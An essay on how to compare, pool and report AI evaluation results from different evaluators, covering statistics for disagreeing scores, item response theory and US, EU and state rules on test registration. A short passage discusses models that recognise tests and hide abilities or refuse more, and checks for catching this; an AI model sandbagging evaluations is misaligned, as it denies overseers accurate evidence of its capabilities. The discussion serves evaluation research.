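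Suppose ten laboratories each measure the lead in the same water five times. Results within each laboratory typically vary by 1 microgram per litre, but the laboratories' averages vary by 4. A laboratory that knows only its own results would state an error of about 1, but someone reading its result should allow for an error of about 4, because another laboratory could easily have reported a different figure.

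AI evaluators usually state only the first kind of error. The 2024 exercise gave some evidence of the second kind, because the first GSM8K results were much further apart than the stated errors could explain. But three institutes are too few for a good estimate, and they met weekly during the work. Their corrected scores show that they could agree after comparing code, but their first scores are a better guide to how much evaluators would differ without such help.

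A proper round robin for AI would need a model that stays the same throughout. Open-weight models are the easiest choice, but evaluators would still have to run them in the same way. NAAIMES warns that some hosting companies may weaken a model, for instance by compressing it. For a closed model, the developer would have to keep one snapshot available until every evaluator had finished. AISI found that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete a cyber range that no model had solved before.

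The evaluators would also need to work separately and submit their results before seeing anyone else's. The organiser could run two rounds with the same tasks. In the first, everyone would follow one written protocol, so any differences beyond chance would come from the software, the hosting or unclear instructions. In the second, each evaluator would use its own prompts and tools. If the scores varied much more in the second round, the extra variation would show how much elicitation matters. The organiser should repeat this with several models, since some may be more sensitive to the setup than others.

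In chemistry, the organiser of a joint test can add a known amount of lead to the water, so laboratories can learn whether they are right as well as whether they agree. Nobody knows the true ability of an AI model. The organiser of an AI test could partly solve this by sending evaluators a stand-in program with prepared answers, of which exactly 60 out of 100 are correct. Any harness that reports a different score has a fault. This check might have revealed the answer-extraction problem in the GSM8K test before the institutes compared their logs, but it couldn't show whether an evaluator is good at elicitation.

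### One tester with secret data

Another way to remove differences between evaluators is to have a single evaluator run all the tests. NIST launched a programme that does this, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 24 July 2026. Under the programme's plan (NIST, 2026), some participants supply unpublished data and an accompanying task, and others supply models. NIST runs all the models on the same data, scores them the same way and publishes the results on a leaderboard, with a measure of uncertainty for each score.

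Developers can't train their models on the data because the data stay secret. The arrangement could also attract data that their owners would never publish. NIST eventually wants to have hundreds of tests and to handle sensitive but unclassified government information.

AITE is still very small, and began with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AITE FAQ* lists the subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos, so none of the first tests is about AI safety. NIST also warns in the FAQ that results on these tasks may not carry over to new ones.

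A central tester would have weaknesses even if it grew. A scoring mistake by NIST would affect every model, and no other evaluator would have the data to find it. NIST could reduce this risk by letting a second institute rerun a sample of the tests. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can opt out. Developers could also submit many versions of a model and advertise the best one, as companies did on Chatbot Arena, unless NIST limits submissions or publishes every score.

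Test questions are also hard to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send the questions there. After the first test, the developer has a copy unless it agrees not to keep one. To avoid this, the tester has to run the model on its own computers, but developers may not want to hand over their most valuable software.

### A small common core

Critics of early standards argue that a fixed protocol would lock in weak methods. Rapid AI progress supports their argument. When the institutes chose GSM8K and SQuAD in 2024, they already suspected that both were too easy for leading models. No model had completed The Last Ones, a cyber test, before April 2026, but by late July four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had all done so. If governments had made it the standard cyber test that spring, it would soon have stopped distinguishing well between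 the strongest models.

Fixed tests also invite gaming, because developers can train their models to do well on them without making the models any safer elsewhere.

However, evaluators can miss errors when they have no shared standard. The three institutes found the cause of the gap in their GSM8K results only because they had run the same test and could compare their logs. If each had chosen its own mathematics test, Singapore's error might have gone unnoticed.

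A small common core would preserve most of this benefit without standardizing everything. Like core outcome sets in medicine, it would be a minimum, and evaluators could add whatever they liked. Each evaluator might run 30 shared tasks with a fixed prompt, tools, budget and scoring rule, then run the same tasks with its own best setup and spend the rest of its time on its own tests.

Suppose two evaluators test the same model. It scores 40% and 41% when both use the fixed setup, and 45% and 65% when each uses its own. The close scores on the fixed setup suggest that their equipment works the same way, so the second evaluator is probably better at elicitation, and its 65% is the better guide to what the model can do. If the scores on the fixed setup had been 40% and 60%, the evaluators should have looked for a fault before drawing any conclusion about the model.

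The tests that evaluators choose to add to the core would also help to detect gaming. A model that does well on the core but badly on several of these added tests of the same ability has probably learned the particular tasks in the core. Evaluators could also keep the core tasks private and replace a few at a time, as researchers could in uplift studies.

Scoring should be uniform in the core and, where possible, in the additions. But if evaluators share a scorer, its biases can affect all their results. In one case, an automatic judge missed half of the harmful Japanese answers from one model. People would need to check a random sample of the scorer's verdicts in every language and for every type of task. The scoring rules would also have to cover partial compliance, broken tools and answers nobody can assess, since these caused many of the disagreements in the joint exercises.

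The network is a natural candidate to maintain the core, and its members have begun to agree on methods. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that by February they had agreed on principles for reproducibility and transparency but were still discussing what information to share. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers a small group of like-minded countries well suited to setting standards for testing and measurement, because such a group has the expertise and can act quickly, but rates it low on legitimacy. That could become a problem when the network's members test models such as Kimi K3, whose developers are in countries outside the network and had no say in the method.

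## How can scores from different evaluators be combined, and when should they not be?

Even evaluators who share core tasks will sometimes report different scores for the same model. An analyst then has to decide whether to average the scores, report the highest or show them side by side. The right choice depends on why the scores differ and what readers want to know.

### Scores of 40 and 60

Suppose evaluators A and B each test the same model on 100 tasks. A reports a score of 40 and B a score of 60, each with a standard error of about 4.9 points. The simple pooled estimate is 50, with a standard error of 3.5 and a 95% confidence interval from 43 to 57, which contains neither evaluator's score.

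A statistic called Q measures the disagreement. It adds up each score's squared distance from the pooled estimate, divided by its squared standard error (here 24):

Q = (40 − 50)² / 24 + (60 − 50)² / 24 = 8.3

If only chance separated two scores, Q would average 1. I² is the share of Q above that level, (8.3 − 1) / 8.3, or 88%. Under Cochrane's rough guide for reviewers, 75% or more is considerable heterogeneity. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in 250.

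If evaluators A and B tested the same version of the model, the difference in their scores must come from their tasks, prompts, tools, limits or scoring, or from a mistake. Because a mistake is possible, Cochrane's first advice is to check the data again.

The random-effects model estimates how far the evaluators' true results are spread. For two studies, the standard methods all give the same formula:

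τ² = ((40 − 60)² − 24 − 24) / 2 = 176

The square root is about 13 points, so the choice of protocol seems to matter almost three times as much as chance. The pooled standard error rises to 10, and the interval now runs from 30 to 70.

Larger tests would not reduce the random-effects standard error. If A and B had each used 10,000 tasks and got the same scores as before, their own standard errors would fall to half a point, but the random-effects standard error would still be 10 points, because for two equally precise evaluators who disagree by more than chance, it is always half the gap between their scores. The only way to learn more is to find out why they disagree or to add evaluators.

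### Why two evaluators are too few

An estimate of spread based on a single gap is very unreliable. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2016) examined this problem for rare diseases, where there may be only two trials. In one of its simulations, the true spread was 2.5 times each study's standard error, close to the ratio in this example, yet the formula estimated the spread as zero 29% of the time. Two evaluators can therefore easily seem to agree even when their protocols are very different.

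The interval from 30 to 70 is also too narrow, because it treats the estimated spread as if it were known exactly. A common correction replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 12.71 when there are only two studies. Here, that gives an interval from −77 to 177 on a test scored from 0 to 100.

Friede and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method as a compromise. The analyst states in advance how large the spread could plausibly be, then updates this assumption with the data. They tested two assumptions, both chosen for drug trials. Applied to A's and B's scores, these give intervals of roughly 29 to 71 and 19 to 81. The interval depends heavily on the assumption, and AI evaluators have few joint tests to base one on.

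With ten evaluators and the same spread, the average would be much more certain, with an interval from about 40 to 60. A prediction interval, which describes where the true result of another, similar evaluator would probably fall, would be wider, from about 18 to 82. Cochrane encourages prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies. For AI tests, they would show readers how little they can conclude from a single evaluator's score.

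### The same tasks or similar tasks

A and B's standard errors also depend on what they want to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a test's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all questions of that kind.

Suppose that with A's setup the model has a 70% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and a 10% chance of solving each task in the other half, which averages 40%. The standard errors, in percentage points, would be as follows.

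| What A wants to know | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 100 tasks | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Accuracy on similar tasks | 4.9 | 3.2 |

A can make the error in its score on these 100 tasks as small as it likes by running them more times. But if A uses that score to estimate performance on similar tasks, the error can't fall below 3 points without new tasks, because the 100 it chose may happen to be easier or harder than the rest.

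The usual formula for pooling scores assumes that evaluator A's and evaluator B's errors are independent. Suppose both used the same 100 tasks, and B's better prompt raised the model's chance of success on each by 20 percentage points. An unusually easy or hard set of tasks would then shift both scores in the same direction. With one run per task, the pooled score's standard error as an estimate of performance on similar tasks would be about 4.1 points instead of 3.5. The gap between the two scores would be even harder to attribute to chance, since neither evaluator had easier tasks.

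Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which other fields already use. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and these determine the chance of a correct answer. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions, which makes it possible to estimate performance on questions outside the test.

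They tried the method on 22 leading models and three tests: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST reports that the method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to ordinary averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision depends on more assumptions, only some of which can be checked against the data.

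The analysis also found differences that average scores don't show. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid logic. On the table task, models tended to answer the same question the same way each time, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic task, the questions varied less in difficulty and the models were less consistent. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore add questions to the table task and repeat runs on the logic task.

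GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings poorly predicted which questions would be hard for them. Evaluators who use expert ratings to match two tests for difficulty may therefore end up with tests that aren't equally hard for models.

The NIST study did not compare evaluators, but an analyst with item-level data from A and B could do so by adding a term for the evaluator to the same kind of model. That would show whether B scored higher on nearly every task, which would suggest better elicitation, or on only a few, which might suggest a scoring fault.

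### Linking tests that use different tasks

If A and B wrote their own tasks, B's may simply have been easier. Item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. A common version is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. The number *a* measures how sharply a task separates weaker models from stronger ones. If ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance of success is 73% when *a* is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2.

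Analysts can put two tests on one scale only if the tests have something in common. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that exam designers use either shared questions or shared test-takers. Shared test-takers are rare in human exams, but an AI model can take any number of tests.

Suppose A and B also tested an older model, which scored 20 with A and 36 with B. On the formula's scale, the gap between 20 and 36 equals the gap between 40 and 60. B's test therefore seems easier by the same amount for both models, and the evaluators agree on how much the new model improves on the older one. If the older model had scored 20 with both, easier tasks would be a less likely explanation, and B probably elicited more of the new model's ability.

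Linking can't distinguish an easier test from better elicitation that helps every model equally. It allows a fair comparison of models, but it doesn't show whether 40 or 60 better reflects what the new model can do. A single shared model is also a weak basis for linking, because its own scores are uncertain. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices, compares how different tests rank the same models and excludes pairs of tests with fewer than 20 models in common.

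Shared tasks can keep a scale consistent as models improve. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed set of anchor tasks to define the scale and adds new tasks when a model is too strong or too weak for the existing ones. In *The Price of Intelligence*, all five tests with suitable data gave the least information about the models at the top of their range, which are the models safety evaluators care about most.

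*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, is the largest of these linking exercises. It uses 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A typical model had scores on only about seven benchmarks, and the researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer. Their method needs only average scores, so it works with results that lack item-level data.

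The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues accept that this is not true, though the assumption worked fairly well for most benchmarks with plenty of data. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on an image test, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. Many scores also came from outside sources that had used different scaffolds, so some apparent differences in ability may come from the setup.

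*Every Eval Ever* shows how a shared format makes such analyses easier. The project analyzed item-level results for three tests in its database: 69 models on 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, 46 models on 63 word puzzles from Wordle Arena, and 55 models on 350 items from JudgeBench. It used the simplest form of item response theory, in which every task separates models equally well. The word puzzles varied more in difficulty than the other tasks and were generally harder.

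The project analysed each test separately, so the three scales are not linked. If the AI models that took the word puzzles were weaker than those that took the other tests, the puzzles would look harder than they are. To link the scales, an analyst would have to fit a single statistical model to all three tests, using the AI models that took more than one of them. The demonstration shows that the data are in a usable form, but not that the three sets of scores can be combined.

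### Safety is more than one ability

A single scale is even less suitable for safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of up to 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. One underlying ability explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. The researchers named these three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

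Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that looked dangerous. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only two were designed to measure excessive refusal. A model could therefore raise its average safety score by refusing more requests, harmful or not.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, scores knowledge, resistance to attack and harm separately because the measures use different units. A model may know how to make something dangerous but refuse to explain it. Another may refuse nearly every request but give usable instructions when it does answer. Averaging the three measures could give both models the same score.

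### One success and many failures

Averages are also misleading when the question is whether a model can do something dangerous at all. Suppose 20 evaluators each test once whether a model can break into a certain network, and only one gets it to succeed, for an average success rate of 5%. If that evaluator can repeat the break-in and has ruled out cheating, the model can do it, and the other 19 results mostly show that the capability is hard to elicit.

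In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out how much each kind of result should count. If a test procedure would produce a false success one time in 20, a success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by up to 20. Finding no sign of the ability on an ordinary set of prompts barely changes those odds, because even a model that has it would rarely show it there.

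When a skilled evaluator's attack fails, it is stronger evidence that the model is safe than when an unskilled evaluator's does. Suppose an attack method works 90% of the time on dangerous models and 10% of the time on safe ones. One failed attack then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Kaur estimates that a passive test of a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 prompts would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. If the method worked equally often on both kinds of model, its failure would not be evidence of safety. Evaluators should therefore report how often a method works on models already known to be safe, as well as on dangerous ones.

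A single failure matters much less when estimating how often a model misbehaves. Kaur compares two possible rates, one twice the other, in a 520-prompt test. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a result with no harmful answers favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even one harmful answer favours the lower rate, because the higher one would produce about five. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a result with no harmful answers favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, and one harmful answer favours the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5.

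When a model gives no harmful answers in *n* independent trials, the analyst can still be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. Two evaluators who use the same protocol can pool their trials to lower this upper limit. For the rarest and most serious harms, however, Kaur concludes that evaluators will need kinds of evidence other than larger benchmarks.

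### Results that only seem independent

Evaluators who use the same harness may all make the same error. Suppose ten of them test a model on different sets of 100 tasks, and a scoring fault lowers every score by 10 points. The pooled standard error would be only about 1.5 points, and I² would probably be low, because lowering every score equally doesn't make the scores disagree. Cochrane warns that counting the same data twice makes a result look more precise than it is, and pooling results from evaluators who share software comes close to doing this.

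One solution is to average the results within each harness first and then compare the harnesses. If nine evaluators using one harness score the model at 40 and a tenth using another scores it at 60, a simple average gives 42, which mostly hides the disagreement. Averaging by harness gives 40 and 60, so the analyst can see the difference and look for its cause. If the tenth evaluator also used a different prompt, the harness may not be the cause.

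The model may also have changed between tests. If evaluator A tested a spring version and evaluator B an autumn one, an average of 50 describes neither version. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which puts models on a single ability scale, therefore treats an updated model as a separate version even when it keeps the same name.

Analysts can sometimes detect such changes from the answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 16 online model services a second time and compared the new answers to 500 questions with the earlier ones. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The other two services seemed to provide the same model under different names, and the method did not tell them apart. A and B could run the same check before pooling their scores if they had kept the answers to some shared questions.

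A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, for instance by hiding an ability or refusing more requests than usual. Agreement between evaluators is then much weaker evidence than it seems, because ten clean results might show only that the model detected ten tests. Kaur points out that if a model switches to one strategy whenever it detects a test, all the results depend on that same strategy.

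Item response theory offers a partial check, because a model that fails easy tasks and passes hard ones produces an unlikely pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to act with extreme caution during a test. When the models did so on only some questions, the check caught at least 90% of cases but also flagged 10% of ordinary models. When they did so on every question, the check caught only 35% of cases, while comparing their scores with earlier ones caught 84%. The models were following simple instructions, so the checks may work less well on a model trained to hide its behaviour.

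### Choosing what to report

The Cochrane handbook chapter *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024) matches each way of combining results to the question it can answer. A similar approach would suit AI evaluations.

| Question | What the analyst needs | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model usually perform under one protocol? | The same model version and measure, independent results, and no sign of missing ones | Pooled average with a confidence interval |
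| How much do results vary between sound protocols? | At least five independent evaluators | Average with a prediction interval |
| What can a skilled user get the model to do? | A well-elicited result, checked for cheating | That result and its conditions, as a minimum |
| How common could a harmful behaviour be? | Many independent trials without a failure, and no sign that the model recognised the test | Upper limit of about 3/*n* |
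| Why do a few evaluators disagree? | Each evaluator's settings and, ideally, item-level data | Side-by-side account |

The analyst should choose the method for combining scores before seeing them. Cochrane says that reviewers should never use a test for heterogeneity to choose between fixed-effect and random-effects models. Even a low I² doesn't make two different measures comparable.

Choosing the highest score after seeing the results also favours lucky scores, as it did on Chatbot Arena. The analyst can avoid this by deciding in advance which protocol better elicits the model's capabilities, or by asking B to repeat its test on new tasks.

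A side-by-side account has to do more than list the scores. Cochrane EPOC, which reviews research on health services, says that describing studies one at a time generally doesn't help readers, and suggests reporting the range of results. McKenzie and Brennan recommend grouping results by the factors that matter most for interpreting them. For AI tests, these could be how much effort went into eliciting the model's abilities or whether safeguards were on. They reject counting how many studies found a statistically significant effect. "Four of five evaluators found no danger" has the same weakness, because the four may have run small tests or elicited the model's abilities poorly.

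The analyst should first confirm that A and B tested the same model version and compare their logs. If A's software misread some answers, A can correct its score, and the two results may then be close enough to pool. If A used a basic prompt and B spent weeks improving its own, B's 60 is more relevant to someone worried about skilled attackers, while A's 40 may be closer to what a casual user would achieve. If nobody can find the cause, the analyst should report both scores with their protocols and say that the difference is unexplained.

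## Who could require registration and a common format, and what is required now?

Journals got researchers to register drug trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones, and drug companies gave the FDA their results because they couldn't sell a drug without its approval. AI developers depend less on outsiders because they can publish safety results on their own websites, and no US law requires them to get approval before releasing a model. Several organisations could still require registration and a common format in exchange for something evaluators want, but most of them have no power over the tests developers run in private.

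### Who could set conditions

Suppose a developer runs 40 tests for dangerous abilities while building a model, many on snapshots it never releases, and describes 12 of the tests in its system card. A government institute with early access runs three more, and university researchers run five after release.

Journals and conferences could reject evaluations that lack a registration number. This would work for the five university tests, because academics need publications. It would not cover the developer's 40 tests unless the company wanted to publish them as research papers.

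Funders could reach mostly the same people by making registration a condition of their grants. This is practical even for large studies, since Hong and colleagues registered their laboratory trial, which an industry body helped fund. But developers pay for their own tests, so a funders' rule would also cover none of the 40.

A developer decides who can test its unreleased model, so it could ask every outside evaluator to register a plan and deliver the results in a shared format. That would cover the institute's three tests. But the developer has little reason to apply the same rule to itself, and it could use its control over access to favour lenient evaluators or prevent publication. Governments would be better placed to negotiate these terms than a small testing firm.

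Government agencies could put similar terms in their contracts, refusing to buy a model unless the developer had registered the tests it relied on and supplied the results in a set format. These terms would probably cover only tests of the version for sale, not tests of earlier snapshots. A developer with plenty of private customers could also decline to sell to the government.

Only a regulator could impose requirements on all 40 tests, and only if the law covered models that the developer never releases. Drug companies had to register their trials with the FDA, but an AI developer can run a test in an afternoon on its own computers and leave no trace outside the company. To find unreported tests, the regulator would also have to inspect the company's computer logs, place staff inside the company or rely on whistleblowers.

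### What the laws ask for

The table shows how close the main European and state rules come to registration and full reporting.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Closest thing to a registered plan | Results covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | A safety framework for each developer | Evaluations relevant to serious risks, reported to the EU's AI Office |
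| California's SB 53 | In force | A published framework with risk thresholds | Public summaries for released models, confidential ones for internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | A published risk framework | Largely modelled on California's law |
| California's SB 813 | In force from 1 January 2027, voluntary | Methods listed in a testing organisation's application | None, only a yearly summary of methods |

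The AI Act has the strongest requirement for common methods. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but the act doesn't name any. The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. Developers who sign it send the AI Office a report on each model that explains how they ran and scored the relevant evaluations and elicited the model's abilities.

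The code also requires evaluations to be internally valid (the result reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test), externally valid (the result holds outside the test) and reproducible. To meet the reproducibility standard, a report would have to include the settings missing from most of the public results that Reuel and colleagues audited. But the public may see only a summary, and developers don't have to register a protocol before each test or submit results in a machine-readable format. Developers also decide which evaluations are relevant, so a regulator could receive a thorough report without learning how many tests the developer left out.

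California's SB 53 is less specific about methods. Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These developers must each publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess models against them and use outside evaluators.

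This framework works a little like a preregistered decision rule. If a company makes a significant change to it, such as raising a threshold, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the company doesn't have to disclose whether it had seen a worrying result before making the change. The framework can also be much vaguer than a protocol. For example, a company could promise to test for hacking ability without specifying the tasks, the number of attempts or the main measure.

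When the company releases a model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. If the framework required only 12 of the 40 tests in the example, the public report would need to cover only those 12. The company could also report that a model fell below a threshold without giving an estimate or a standard error, and that result couldn't be used in a meta-analysis. In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law doesn't set a standard format.

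SB 53 does cover some unpublished assessments. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries could alert officials to a problem, but they wouldn't help outside analysts because they are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

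The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Leaving out a bad result might break this rule, but the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Officials would also have to find out about the omitted result. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

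Supporters see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that because AI changes quickly, early rules could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could expose society to serious risks. California therefore lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. The report acknowledges that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The lack of a common format is a serious weakness if the aim is to accumulate evidence, because each company can choose measures that can't be compared with those of other companies.

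New York's law originally differed from California's but is now closer to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced much of the text with wording similar to California's but kept several of New York's own provisions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Davis Polk (2026) summarises the duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed risk management documents and reporting safety incidents.

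These duties probably leave the same gaps as California's. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules. If its powers extend to the contents of safety disclosures, the office could ask for a shared record of each result without a new law. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, so a format developed by one state could spread to the others.

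### Registering auditors instead of tests

California passed two more laws on 9 September 2026, both about organisations that check AI systems. The first, SB 813, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to list the benchmarks, measures and methods they plan to use. Once designated, they must report each year on their methods, funding and governance. They can charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the findings.

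An application describes an organisation's general approach, so it wouldn't show whether the organisation changed the main measure of a particular test. The yearly report doesn't have to include test results either. SB 813 also doesn't require developers to use these organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible.

The law does create one incentive. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI, the court can consider an audit the company had under a recognised standard, although the audit doesn't settle the case. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore pay for an audit, and if the standard included registration and full reporting, that worry could encourage both.

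The state has until 1 January 2028 to set the detailed requirements. It must hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it should match the requirements to existing audit standards where practicable so that results are comparable. The working groups could agree on a shared record format, but the law does not require them to.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of auditors. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state has until 1 January 2029 to open it. Each auditor will get a unique number, and from that date unregistered auditors can't sell audits of compliance with state law. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. An analyst could use the registry to confirm who an auditor is, but not to count the audits it has carried out or find the ones that went badly.

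Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations. Bogen called the two laws a small step towards a uniform standard. OpenAI also welcomed them but would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments nationwide.

### Bills before Congress

Three federal bills would go further, though none had become law when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a programme for evaluating advanced AI and the power to block dangerous models. The bills would not override stronger state laws.

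| Bill | Who would run the tests | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding safety standards, and tests before internal or external use |

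The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reveal private tests. Government evaluators working inside a company could learn about tests missing from its reports, much as FDA staff could compare a drug company's results with its original protocols. They would also test models before internal use, which SB 53 covers only through the company's own summaries. However, most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

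The MONITOR Act would let the regulator refuse to consider any test that the developer hadn't registered in advance, a power close to the FDA's. Developers would then register the tests they expected to pass but might still run others in secret, so the regulator would also need a rule against unregistered tests and a way to detect them.

Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions no duty to register protocols, publish every result or use a set format. The bills deal mainly with who tests a model and who can stop its release. If one passed, the new regulator might add these requirements in its detailed rules. US officials did this for drug trials in the Final Rule, nine years after Congress passed the law on reporting results.

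### Federal tests with unpublished rules

The federal government already tests models through voluntary arrangements, but outsiders know little about the methods. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that the government calls a model a "covered frontier model" if its abilities pass a classified threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

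The federation mainly objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The extra step would take time, but the federation considers the delay manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

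This would improve the tests without making their results public. It also would not cover developers' other tests, because the order concerns cyber abilities and the government's own assessment.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, it did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start. Even if the framework contains an excellent common protocol, evaluators elsewhere can't adopt it without seeing it. Keeping the tasks secret makes sense, but secrecy is harder to justify for the list of fields in a result or the rule for counting attempts, which would be of little use to an attacker.

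Federal officials may have more influence over developers than the word "voluntary" suggests. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing system in effect formalises the administration's current approach. Officials who can delay a release could also ask for a registered protocol, but without a legal requirement they might ask some companies for more than others.

Six companies have also promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. Their voluntary agreement with President Trump covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, September 2026). On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set the first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding.

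OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are due to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, before the January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor with access to a company's computer logs could compare the tests the company ran with the tests it reported, and publish only the two totals. This would show how much selective reporting there was without exposing dangerous details, but the company would have to agree to it.

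A company that picks its own auditor may pick a lenient one. A short notice on the federation's page *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* describes a clearinghouse that would assign auditors neutrally. Neutral assignment would make auditors less dependent on pleasing the company, but they would still need its cooperation to see its private tests.

### A centre with a new name and no power to compel

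The US government's main testing centre, CAISI, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) as part of a wider change in federal language. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported in November that the government had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

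The new name doesn't give the centre any power over developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's work as making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, helping industry write voluntary standards, and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The centre could add registration to its agreements, and a developer that valued early government testing might accept.

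The centre's other duties may make it cautious. It represents US interests against what it considers burdensome foreign regulation and works for American dominance of international standards. Developers may cooperate more willingly with an agency that supports their industry, but foreign evaluators might not trust a format that serves one country's commercial aims.

Evaluators need permanent identifiers as much as models do, because their names can change. The centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 still carries its old name, CAISI, so a database that identifies evaluators only by name could count one organisation as two.

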